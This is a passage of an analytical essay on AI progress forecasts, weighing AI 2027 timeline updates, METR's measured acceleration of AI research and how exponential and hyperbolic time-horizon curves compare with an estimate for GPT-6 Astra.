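Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the AI 2027 story. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of this by November. They now think an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

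Most of the new forecasts come from simple trends with finite targets. A straight-line extrapolation of AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, gives July or September 2027. An exponential fitted to reported gains in researchers' productivity gives mid-2028. The forecasters also ran their full model and kept only the runs that matched the 1.7 figure, which gave a median of February 2027. That result deserves the least weight, because it relies on a model that had just produced a serious error the forecasters could not yet explain.

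The evidence has weaknesses too. Anthropic had METR remove most of the information that METR had found most useful, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. When METR included models from all developers, progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.4 instead of 1.9. If AI caused 80% of that smaller acceleration, it would be speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.3. METR would not be surprised by a total factor anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

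Even a reliable 1.9 would not establish hyperbolic growth, because it compares only two periods, and progress could have moved to a steeper straight line and stayed there. But it is much better evidence of feedback than a bend in a chart of time horizons, because METR looked at what was causing the change. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

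### The 2025 curve after a year and a half

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable AI progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 story. The August update put it at 70–90%. These figures average many indicators, so they don't test the time-horizon curve by itself.

That curve predicts 80% horizons, but the figure of about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra is a 50% horizon. The 50% horizon was about five times the 80% horizon for GPT-5, and it is four times the 80% horizon for METR's curve with b = 1. GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is therefore probably between 7.5 and 10 hours. The table compares this range with each curve's prediction for mid-September 2026, when the model was already in use. Each curve starts from 15 minutes in April 2025.

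| Curve | 80% horizon in mid-September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Exponential, doubling every 7 months | 1.4 hours |
| Exponential, doubling every 4.5 months | 3.7 hours |
| Hyperbola, each doubling 10% shorter | 6.4 hours |
| Estimate for GPT-6 Astra | 7.5–10 hours |

The hyperbola has done best, and METR's original seven-month trend was far too slow. This is a success for a curve that titotal considered barely justified, but it isn't decisive, because the 4.5-month exponential is still just possible if the measured horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

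The full AI 2027 model did much worse than this simple curve. It added the expected effect of AI on research, and with Jurkovic's central values its hyperbola reached a horizon of 1.5 months, or 250 hours, by mid-2026, which was at least 25 times too high. The bug accounts for some of the error. The simple curve's success is also hard to interpret, because the forecasters meant the 10% rule to describe growth without AI helping with research, while the real horizons include whatever help there was.

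The simple hyperbola and a steady exponential will soon diverge. At the start of 2028, a year before its singularity date, the hyperbola gives an 80% horizon of about 1,500 hours. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months from their present level, they will be between 150 and 200 hours by then. A difference that large should be easy to see, if METR can still measure it. Measuring a horizon of 1,500 hours requires tasks that take a skilled person about nine months, and METR would have to find people to do them.
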